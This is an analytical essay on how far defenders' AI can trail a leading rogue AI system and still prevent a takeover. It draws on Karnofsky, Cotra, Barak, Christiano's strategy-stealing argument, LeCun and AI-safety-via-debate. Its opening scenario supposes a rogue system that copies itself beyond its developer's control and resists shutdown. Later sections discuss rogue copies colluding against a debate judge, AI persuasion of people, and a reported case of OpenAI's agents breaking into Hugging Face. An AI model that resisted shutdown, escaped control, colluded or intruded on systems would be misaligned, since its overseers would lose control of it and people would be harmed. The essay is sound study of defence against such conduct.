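# How far defenders' AI can lag behind a leading AI system and still protect people

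## What it means for a defender's AI to lag behind

One concern of AI safety research is that an AI system more capable than people could act against their interests and take control from them. Most proposals for preventing this focus on how to train, test or confine the dangerous system. Governments, banks, armies and software firms already use AI, and they would go on using it if a dangerous system appeared. Their AI would probably be weaker than that system, and a smaller line of research is about how much weaker it can be and still protect people.

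Suppose a company finishes training a new AI system that beats all others at programming, scientific research and persuasion. The system has goals that its developers did not intend. It copies itself to computers the company does not control and resists every attempt to shut it down. Meanwhile, banks screen payments with a model that another company released five months earlier. An army guards its networks with a model of similar age, and software firms run such models around the clock to find and fix flaws in their code. Their users have good reason to trust these older models. The new system would beat any of them in an equal contest, but the contest may not be equal, because the new system has to carry out a takeover while the older models only have to help stop one.

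The *leading system* is the most capable AI system in existence at a given time, whoever runs it. A *rogue system* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and the public did not choose and that resists correction. A system can be one without being the other, but the case above is hard because one system is both. *Defenders' AI*, such as the bank's payment screener, is the AI that governments, firms or individuals use for monitoring, cyber defense, analysis and building protection.

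The *actual lag* is how far the defenders' AI trails the leading system, in months or in measured capability. Someone with access to both could measure it, at least roughly. The *tolerable lag* is the largest lag at which the defenders' AI still prevents a takeover. No benchmark measures it, because it depends on what the rogue system would try, what stands in its way and how people respond. The two are easy to confuse. If freely available models are four months behind the best ones, that is the actual lag, and no one can conclude from it that the public is safe or doomed without some estimate of the tolerable lag.

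The central claim can then take the form of an inequality. Protection holds as long as

actual lag < tolerable lag

with both lags in the same unit and at the same moment. Each side moves for its own reasons. The actual lag grows when the leading developer speeds up, or when a bank spends a season testing a model before it dares to use it. The tolerable lag can grow without any improvement in the defenders' AI, for instance because engineers have removed the flaws that an attacker would have used. A government that wants more safety can therefore work on either side, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which side is easier to move.

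The same inequality affects what a takeover requires. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses, and the size of that lead depends on the opposition. A system somewhat better than the best human experts, running in many copies, might have a decisive advantage over people with no AI. The same system might fail against people whose banks, armies and software firms run capable AI, and would then need a larger lead to succeed. The tolerable lag is the size at which a lead becomes decisive, and weaker AI protects people by making that size larger.

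A weaker AI may be able to hold off a stronger one, partly because of *verification*, which means checking whether a piece of work or a claim is correct rather than producing it. An accountant who could never have designed a complicated merger can still find that its figures don't add up. Defenders can also use *capability-independent defenses*, which work without the defender having to out-think the attacker. If a power station's controls have no connection to any network, a more capable hacker can't reach them over the internet any more easily than a less capable one, though the more capable one may be better at bribing an engineer. If such defenses covered every route to a takeover, the lag would not matter. No society is close to that, so its protection depends partly on how good its AI is.

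### Cautious actors and the minefield

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the image of a race through a minefield to explain the defensive use of AI. Each player wants to be ahead, but one who runs too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. Karnofsky divides the players into cautious ones, who take the risk of AI with dangerous aims very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hopes that at any given time the cautious players together will have the power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

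So cautious players cannot simply abstain, because the incautious would then end up with the stronger systems. They have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough that their own AI does not cause a disaster. Karnofsky lists several things they should do, including safety research, tests that show whether a system is dangerous, deals to slow the race, and monitoring of other projects. He also recommends defensive deployment, in which cautious actors hold back a system until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and then urgently use it to protect against less careful developers. He thinks they should deploy when the risk of holding back exceeds the risk of going ahead, but warns that developers will find it easy to judge this in their own favor.

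Karnofsky gives two examples of how safe AI could limit a dangerous AI. If many firms use AI to find and patch security holes, a dangerous AI finds fewer of them. If safe AI systems already do most of the paid work, a dangerous one has more trouble earning money and gaining allies. But both examples make the large assumption that the safe and dangerous AI have similar power. A rogue system that is well ahead may find holes that the defenders' AI missed, and it may offer its allies more than the safe systems can.

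Cautious developers are also likely to lag because making an AI system trustworthy takes extra work, called the alignment tax, which slows only those who do it. Karnofsky considers a fortunate case in which a safe system takes only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, and he still finds it nerve-wracking because so many players could skip the extra 10%. The minefield argument therefore supports defensive deployment but does not show that it works when defenders are late.

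In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compares defenders' need for AI to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Auditors may need AI once AI commits subtler fraud at much higher volumes, she writes, and software developers already need it to patch flaws as fast as AI discovers them. But if one company got far enough ahead, ordinary institutions and every rival's AI might both be inadequate against its system, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". In that case, the actual lag of everyone else's AI would exceed the tolerable lag, and the only AI good enough for defense would be the one people need defending from.

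### Converting months into capability

How outmatched defenders are at a given lag depends on how fast the leading system is improving. Months are therefore a convenient unit for lag but a poor guide to the defenders' disadvantage.

For a capability that doubles at a steady rate, the conversion is simple. If the capability doubles every D months and the defenders are L months behind, the leading system is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lag is three quarters of a doubling, which gives a factor of about 1.7. A six-month lag is one and a half doublings, or about 2.8. Now let the doubling time fall to two weeks. If a month counts as four weeks, three months contain six doublings and six months contain twelve, so the factors become 64 and about 4,000. (Calendar months are slightly longer than four weeks, and the exact factors are nearer 90 and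 8,000. The round numbers will do.)

| Doubling time | Factor for a 3-month lag | Factor for a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 64 | about 4,000 |

Three and six months are also the lags that people in this debate have claimed defenders could tolerate, and the table gives readers a reason to ask what doubling time such a claim assumes.

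Doubling times often refer to the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, uses this measure for hacking and other cyber tasks. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for cyber tasks that models complete unassisted at roughly eight months; later estimates are shorter. Suppose the defenders' AI can complete one-hour tasks. If task length doubles every four months, a leading system three months ahead can complete tasks of about an hour and forty minutes. If it doubles every two weeks, a system three months ahead can complete tasks that take an expert eight working days, and one six months ahead can complete tasks that take two years of work.

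A tolerable gap in capability can also be converted into a lag in time. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders can withstand a system three times as capable as their own. They can then be a little over six months behind if capability doubles every four months, but only a little over three weeks behind if it doubles every two weeks. The tolerable lag shrinks to about an eighth even though the defense hasn't changed. A tolerable lag in months therefore goes out of date whenever the pace of AI progress changes. A tolerable gap in capability is more stable, but it may not stay fixed either, because a jump in capability may open a new kind of attack.

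The usual explanation of how doubling times could collapse is a feedback loop in AI research. Researchers use an AI system to help build its successor, which is better at research, so the next system arrives sooner and is better still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI speeding up the development of future AI. If the leading developer has a strong feedback loop and keeps its best system for its own use, defenders get none of the benefit until much later.

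The loop can widen the gap in capability without lengthening the lag in months. Consider two developers on the same path, one three months behind the other, with a four-month doubling time. The leader's advantage is a factor of 1.7. Then the leader's loop takes hold and its doubling time drops to two weeks. Three months later, when the second developer reaches the point where the loop took hold, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64, though the lag is still three months. Cotra argues that the top companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that a rapid feedback loop would turn the same few months into a much larger gap in capability. She thinks there is a "good chance" that a company a few months ahead at the critical time would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors', but stresses that this depends on how fast the takeoff is. The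 factor is largest while the leader is improving fastest. If progress then slowed, the second developer would close most of the gap, provided that it and its customers were still in a position to do so.

The loop exists today only in part. In October 2026 OpenAI estimated, from internal measurements, that its agents succeed on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varies by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that people remain a core part of the research process. These are a company's figures about itself, and doubling the success rate on shorter tasks in seven months is substantial. But they describe faster research that still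 involves people, which falls short of a two-week doubling time.

A second caution about all of these factors is that they measure capability, which is different from fighting power. Completing tasks 64 times as long does not mean that a system has the strength of an army 64 times as large, or that it will win 64 contests out of 65. How much the extra capability helps depends partly on the defense. If a bank's only protection is an AI screener that judges whether payments look normal, even a modest advantage might be enough for an attacker's system to find a fraud that passes. The same advantage helps much less if the bank also holds every large transfer until two officers have confirmed it in person. The factors alone therefore don't prove that defenders lose in the bottom row of the table or that they are fine in the second.

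### Current readings of the lag

Nobody has measured the lag between trusted AI and a rogue leading system, because no such pair exists. The closest comparison is the lag between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an interface the developer controls. The strongest models have generally been closed.

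Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, then averaged the gaps. This standard is lenient, because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the statistical re-runs. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher, the same data gave an average gap of six months.

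Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 points on its index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. It compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released more than eight months apart. The gap is therefore four months by the lenient count, six by the strict one, and about eight by the time OpenAI took to make the same gain. All three are valid estimates, and they differ because progress is uneven, the scores are uncertain, and each estimate defines the lag differently.

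On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. The high end comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. On one, which has 32 steps across some 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they contain no human defenders to interrupt the attack. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center,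 also judged in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

More recent figures do not show a clear further narrowing. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3, scored 160, about the same as the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The top closed models now score 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The October figure does not show that the gap has widened from AISI's 4 to 7 months, because AISI counts from one release date to another, whereas the October figure counts back from the present.

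The difference in counting matters because a model's lag keeps growing after its release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, followed one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On November 4, when its weights became public, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed and it had not changed. A defender's lag also grows by a day each day and drops when a better model goes into service. An average lag of four months therefore includes days when the lag is a good deal longer. A rogue system that can choose when to act would presumably choose one of those days, so the inequality has to hold when the lag is longest.

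A gap in points also differs from a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a tracker by the GitHub user yaroslavvb, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag in months doesn't reflect that nine-point gap, because it measures only how long ago the frontier passed GLM-5.2's level, not how far it has advanced since.

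The published figures are probably too small. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds the caveat that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and so exaggerate the gap. Developers also do not always release their most capable models. This is probably the most serious problem for defenders, because a rogue system might well be an unreleased model, which would be ahead of every model in these comparisons.

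Most defenders, however, are not limited to open-weight models. A bank can buy access to closed models, and the best of these have similar scores. Mantell and Stewart give Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 on the general index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. If one company's public model went rogue, a rival's would be almost as capable. The open-weight figures apply to defenders who need their own copy of the model. An army, for example, may not want its defenses to depend on a private company's servers during a crisis. AISI says the benefits of open weights include that users can run them privately and that no provider can alter or withdraw them.

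Either way, the readings compare open models with closed ones, not trusted models with a rogue one. Being open to download doesn't make a model trustworthy, and a closed model can be ahead without being rogue. AISI assumes that defenders have the strongest closed models and that attackers will get similar abilities without safeguards some months later, so a longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare. When the rogue system is the leading one, a longer lag puts defenders at a greater disadvantage.

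In at least one real case, the defender had the weaker AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated. The episode shows that a firm under attack from a leading company's agents will use whatever capable model it can run. It is thin evidence of how far defenders can safely lag, because the agents were not trying to take over anything larger than one company's systems.

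Cotra proposes shortening the actual lag by requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally. No developer could then run a private system months ahead of what a bank or an army can buy. The rule would help a lot against a company that hoards its best AI, but much less against a rogue system, since the newest model on sale might be the rogue system itself. In that case, buyers would have no lag but nothing they could trust to defend them.

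## Whether more resources make up for weaker AI

Defenders with weaker AI may have much more of it. A rogue system that had just escaped its developer might run on a few thousand stolen chips, while governments and firms would still control nearly all the world's computers, as well as its money, factories and police forces. Boaz Barak and Paul Christiano have each argued that this kind of imbalance could let people defend themselves against a powerful AI system with bad goals. Both mostly consider defenders whose AI is about as good as the rogue's, so their arguments need testing before anyone relies on them for defenders with weaker AI.

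### Relative power

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He means an AI system far more capable than people that does not pursue the goals they intended.

He starts from the premise that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others, and uses North Korea as his example. He cites estimates that the country has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and notes that it probably has chemical and biological weapons too. If the country and its arsenal had been moved 200 years into the past, it might have ruled the world. Today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per capita.

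Barak treats intelligence, to a first approximation, as measurable in units of computing power, or compute. People can use compute to cause harm, to ensure safety, or for neutral commercial purposes. He argues that the world is fairly orderly today because spending on defense, policing and other protection far exceeds what criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend. Better AI makes each unit of compute more effective for both sides, so the present balance should hold as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'. He wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

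He cautions that the "safe ratios" could change because AI may help attackers more than defenders. He doesn't estimate how far they could move, but he gives reasons to expect a limit. AI cannot amplify an attacker's resources infinitely. The resources needed for an attack probably grow faster than the damage it does, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He also doubts that a lack of intelligence is attackers' main limitation. Those behind Pearl Harbor, September 11 and October 7 might not have attacked if they had predicted the results better, while the defenders could have benefited from more intelligence.

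A lag weakens this argument. Compute fairly measures intelligence only if everyone runs equally good AI, and a chip does less useful work running last year's model than running this year's. Barak also expects aligned systems, meaning those that reliably pursue the goals people give them, to discover any dangerous new technology first, which gives people time to prepare. But if the leading system is rogue, it will probably discover the technology first, and defenders will start preparing only after the attacker has it.

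North Korea's rivals today are both richer and technologically more advanced, so Barak's comparison can't show whether wealth alone would contain it. If today's North Korea were moved back 200 years, it would have only a few percent of the world's people but might still win, because everyone else would be two centuries behind. No number of cannons would stop a ballistic missile, so more resources would not make up for the lag against that particular attack. Barak is right that no absolute level of intelligence guarantees disaster, but his example suggests that a large enough lag can cancel an overwhelming advantage in resources.

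### Copying the rogue system's strategy

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, offers a more precise argument. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He asks whether humans can then expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The argument that they can has three steps:

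1. Humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI.
2. Each group uses a strategy that gains influence as effectively as the AI's strategy does.
3. By symmetry, all 100 parties expect the same share, so the AI ends up with 1% and the humans with 99%.

The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, people with the same resources have a counterpart plan that would gain them about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later how to use the influence, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used.

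The symmetry step comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total of 1 and nobody's share can be negative. Taylor's games are also symmetric, so if players swap actions, they swap shares. She proves that a coalition with at least (m − 1)/m of the players, where m is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (m − 1)/m of the total on average if it knows how the other side chooses its actions. The coalition splits into m − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each group picks its actions at random in the same way as the opponents. The opponents and each of these groups then expect the same share, so the opponents expect at most 1/m. Setting m to 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

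This result is a minimum that a majority can sometimes exceed. Taylor also constructs a game in which any majority that acts together can take almost everything. Christiano similarly argues that, in practice, a large human coalition doesn't have to copy a minority's bad strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out.

The 99% is also an average. If the contest ends with one party taking everything, an expected share of 1% for the rogue system means a 1% chance that it takes over completely. Christiano mainly cares about how much of the future humans can expect to influence, whereas the tolerable lag depends on whether a takeover happens. A government might willingly give up 1% of its influence but be alarmed by a 1% chance of losing all of it.

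The strategy-stealing assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI has a good way to make money, Christiano writes, an aligned AI can do the same, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". He admits there is no clean argument for the assumption in general, and concludes that it isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail.

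### How a lag interferes with copying

In Taylor's model, all players have the same actions available and get the same results from them. If the rogue system has better AI, it has options that the others lack, and the theorem no longer applies. How much this hurts the defenders depends on the strategy.

If the rogue system makes money by trading on financial markets, Christiano expects an aligned AI to find an equally good strategy by the same kind of search, rather than by watching the trades and imitating them. A weaker AI searches less well, so it may never find the trading method. The defenders then have to infer the method from the trades they can see, which may reveal little about the forecasts behind them. Taylor sees copying as difficult even between equally capable agents. The best way for an agent to gain resources depends on its circumstances, such as its location, so copying it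 means working out how it turns those circumstances into a plan. Even a leaked full description of the trading method won't help the defenders if the method depends on market forecasts that only the stronger system can make.

Other strategies are easy to copy. If the rogue system buys land next to power stations, a government can buy land there too, without clever AI.

If the defenders' AI is a few months behind on the same path, it may find the trading method by itself a few months later, which is a modest loss if the method takes years to pay off. But if the strategy is a surprise attack that destroys the defenders' ability to respond, finding it later would not help, because the advantage goes to whoever strikes first.

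### Christiano's own list of failures

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several would help a rogue system even if the defenders' AI did not lag.

| Possible failure | How it helps the other side | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AI but can't give it their goals | The most important failure |
| Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things, so people today can't secure what they want | Important historically, but not a major worry |
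| Other alignment problems | Institutions that pursue their own aims may outcompete those that serve people | A real problem, but a smaller one than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | An AI that doesn't need living humans can threaten them with a plague or wreck ecosystems | A serious liability, but extreme protection would be workable |
| Persuasion as fragility | An attacker can change what people want, and so change what their AI does | Isolation would help, but people may refuse it |
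| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complex values | More important than fragility |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A small minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half | Unsure, but it could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Those who don't mind destroying the world can take risks that others can't | Probably not a big deal |
| Unity and coordination | AI systems with simple, explicit goals may cooperate better than people | Probably not a big problem |
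| Simulations | People might also have influence through simulated civilizations | Very strange, but no obvious failure |
| Other preferences | People spend on the present, while the AI spends everything on the future | Probably a small effect, though he isn't confident |

Christiano imagines that people might be unable to build capable AI that shares their goals. A lag is a milder version of this alignment failure, in which they can build such AI only later or in a weaker form. It would probably also make persuasion more dangerous, because a stronger system is likely to be better at persuading people and weaker AI may be worse at warning them that they are being manipulated.

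Human fragility puts defenders at a disadvantage even when their AI is as capable as the attacker's. An AI system that needs no food or air can threaten to release a plague, and defenders who want to keep people alive can't make the same threat back. A minority willing to destroy the world has the same advantage. These asymmetries reduce the defenders' margin, so they shorten the lag that defenders can tolerate.

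### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, objects that an AI system safe enough to trust might compete poorly. Christiano wants aligned AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it keeps its user informed and in control. Dai argues that a system that defers to its user's short-term wishes will also go along with the user's mistakes, so it will do worse than a system that plans for the long run with superhuman skill, especially when unaligned systems can exploit those mistakes.

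Christiano replies that short-term preferences include more than narrow orders. An example is an instruction to make the user money and leave the user in control of it, or better, to acquire flexible influence that the user can direct. Dai answers that Christiano's earlier examples, such as scheduling an appointment, were much narrower. He suspects that Christiano uses the term vaguely, with a narrow meaning when arguing that the AI is safe and a broad one when arguing that it can compete. Christiano responds that the narrow examples describe steps in training. The final deployed AI would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know everything that unaligned systems know about which resources are useful.

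Dai also worries about cryptic strategies that the aligned AI can't observe or can't understand. Christiano repeats that the aligned AI doesn't need to observe anything, because it can use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find the strategy. Dai points out that the procedures can't be identical, because an unaligned AI plans toward a specific final goal and the aligned AI has no such goal. Christiano accepts that the assumption is, in substance, that good plans for a particular long-term goal translate into good plans for acquiring flexible influence.

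Dai gives the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent is gaining better positions but be unable to do anything about it without handing all his decisions to an AI that plays purely to win. Christiano holds that if the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful than those the user's own AI is gathering, the AI would do better by the user's own standards by following the others. He says he won't have much time to continue, and the two do not settle the point.

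Christiano and Dai disagree largely about whether a trusted AI system can be as good as an untrusted one. When the defenders' AI lags, it isn't as good, at least for a while. Christiano's best reply relies on an aligned AI that knows as much about gaining influence as the unaligned one. Defenders who are six months behind don't have that AI, so Dai's chess player fairly represents their situation even if Christiano is right about corrigibility. The defenders do, however, have far more resources.

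### A toy model of shares

How much would many more pieces help? Suppose a rogue system gets k times as much influence from each unit of resources as everyone else does. This k covers its better AI and any other advantage, such as not caring whether people survive. If the rogue system holds 1% of resources and each side's influence is proportional to its resources multiplied by its effectiveness, the rogue's share is

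k / (k + 99)

In Christiano's case, k is 1 and the rogue gets 1%. It gets about 9% when k is 10 and half when k is 99. The result also depends heavily on how much the rogue starts with.

| Advantage per unit of resources (k) | Share if it holds 0.1% | Share if it holds 1% | Share if it holds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 99 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 999 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

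A rogue system hiding on stolen chips may belong in the left-hand column. One that has secretly taken control of a large developer's data centers might belong in the right-hand column, where a tenfold advantage is enough for more than half.

Nobody has measured k, and it may not have a single value. A stronger system's advantage might be enormous in writing software and negligible in owning farmland. k also doesn't have to match a lead in measured capability. If it did, the 64-fold lead that comes with a three-month lag and a two-week doubling time would give a rogue system with 1% of resources 39% of influence. Doubling the defenders' resources would then make up for only one more doubling time of lag, which is two weeks in this case.

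The calculation also assumes that influence is proportional to strength. In many contests, the larger side's advantage is more than proportional to its size, and Barak makes the related point that large attacks take disproportionately more resources. Suppose influence depends on the square of each side's strength. With 1% of resources and a k of 10, the rogue then gets about 1% of influence instead of 9%. But squaring helps the rogue once it is the stronger side. With a k of 200, it gets 80% instead of 67%. The two sides are still equal at a k of 99.

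The model also treats all of the defenders' resources as active. In practice, most of the world's computers would be doing payroll, advertising and other work that Barak classes as neutral. Christiano makes the same point under "other preferences". If the AI uses all its resources to gain influence and people use only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with 10% instead of 1%. In the formula, the 99 becomes 9.9, so a rogue system with a k of 10 reaches half. Shifting compute from neutral uses to defense could therefore help as much as a large improvement in the defenders' AI, and governments could probably do it sooner.

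The formula describes a single division of influence, but a lead can compound. If the rogue system's resources double every year relative to everyone else's, its share grows from 1% to half in under seven years. Defenders would then have years to notice and react, and a majority that reacts can seize the rogue's computers and freeze its accounts as well as compete for its share.

### A specialized defender with equal compute

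Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim in a public Facebook debate in 2019. He was responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid being switched off. The last safeguard LeCun listed was a second machine designed only to neutralize the dangerous one. He wrote that this machine "will win every time" as long as it has about as much computing power as its opponent, on the grounds that a specialist machine is always better than a generalist (*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*). The Next Web (2019) printed the same wording.

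If LeCun were right, defenders wouldn't need most of the world's compute, because specialized AI would let them win with only as much as the rogue system has. But his only evidence is the general rule that specialized systems beat general ones, which is doubtful here. A chess program beats a general-purpose AI system at chess because the game never changes. A machine built to neutralize a rogue system can't know in advance whether it will face hacking, bribery or a new weapon, because the rogue system chooses how to attack. It may therefore need nearly as broad a range of skills as the rogue system. The rogue system can also benefit from specialization by writing specialized programs or running existing ones.

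LeCun's condition also leaves out the quality of the AI. Two machines with the same amount of compute aren't evenly matched if one runs a better model. A defender that is behind would need specialization to help it more than the lag hurts it, and LeCun gives no reason to expect it always would.

The other participants were divided. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had written an article with LeCun playing down the risk of an AI takeover, suggested "protector robots" at least as well armed as the dangerous ones. Russell called an idea of this kind "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who was moderating, took Russell to mean that the defensive machines would have weapons and could have misaligned goals too. LeCun replied that he was thinking of something more like a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems, not people.

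LeCun's claim is more plausible for fixed tasks. A program trained only to spot forged payments may beat a more capable general system at that task with the same computing power, and a bank can run it on every transaction. But the rogue system can then look for other ways to steal.

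## When a weaker system can check a stronger one's work

A bank's payment checker can be weaker than the system it guards against partly because judging a payment usually takes less skill than inventing a new fraud. For some tasks, the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it is enormous. Factoring the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers, which means recovering the primes from it, is practically impossible, but anyone with a laptop can check a proposed answer by multiplying the two numbers and comparing the result. This check takes a split second, according to Cook (2024) in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*.

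A weaker system can check proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, whether they came from a student or from the leading system. Wrong factors won't give the right product, however capable the proposer. For this one task, defenders' AI can lag almost without limit, and defenders would like as many of their decisions as possible to be this easy to check.

Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a range of cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher has an answer key or a programmer has a broad set of tests. Writing good tests is slow, but defenders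 can do it once, before any dangerous system exists. However, the tests will catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

Machine-checked proofs make even long arguments easy to check. The author writes each step in a formal language, and a short program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking takes no ingenuity, even though finding the proof may take a great deal, and the program rejects an invalid proof at its first bad step, however persuasive it sounds. Engineers can prove facts about software in the same way. The guarantee covers only the statement as written, so a valid proof of the wrong statement gives no protection. It also assumes that no one has tampered with the checking program.

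### Debate before a weaker judge

Few of the questions a government or bank faces can be stated formally. AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor on such questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two strong AI systems argue in front of a weaker human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

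The theoretical result uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer the questions in a class called P. If one strong system gives it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles like factoring. If it judges a debate whose number of turns also grows polynomially, it can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that each class is larger than the one before.

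The reason is that a debate has the form of a game. Call the debaters Alice and Bob, and let H be the judge. Alice's answer is right if

there is a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a statement x₂ … such that H accepts

and every problem in PSPACE can take this form. The judge sees only one path through this enormous tree of possible arguments. If both players play perfectly, one path is enough, because a player who is wrong has no winning move.

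Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when the true number is 78,498. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. She then splits it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. No computer could test every number of up to 300 digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime would take only about 1,000 rounds.

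The same paper reports a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing pixels, one at a time, to a weak classifier that could see nothing else. One program was honest, and the other had to commit to a false digit in advance. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The dishonest program could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, which gave the classifier a large advantage. When people argue about a company's accounts or an enemy's plans, they can also dispute the underlying facts.

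The theorem assumes perfect play. To pick the right half, Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is false, so he must be able to count primes as well as she can. A weaker Bob would have to guess. Debate therefore makes up for a weak judge, but not for a weak critic. That is a problem for defenders who lag, because the only critic equal to the leading system may be another copy of it. If the system is rogue, the two copies may help each other instead of exposing each other's lies.

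Later theory eases this requirement somewhat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes a variant of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. The theorem covers only formal problems so far, but if it carried over to practical questions, a weaker but trustworthy critic could counter a stronger, dishonest one.

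The theorem also assumes a judge that never errs, and Irving and colleagues doubt that people come close. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A judge may also have to rule on a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics they have never studied. Bob could lead the judge to the first faulty step, but the judge would still have to assess an inference full of words they don't understand. Other questions depend on weighing many weak pieces of evidence together, which is hard in a debate that examines one line of argument at a time. Irving and colleagues accept that debate may fail on some questions, but they worry less about judges who end up admitting ignorance than about successful lies, which could be disastrous.

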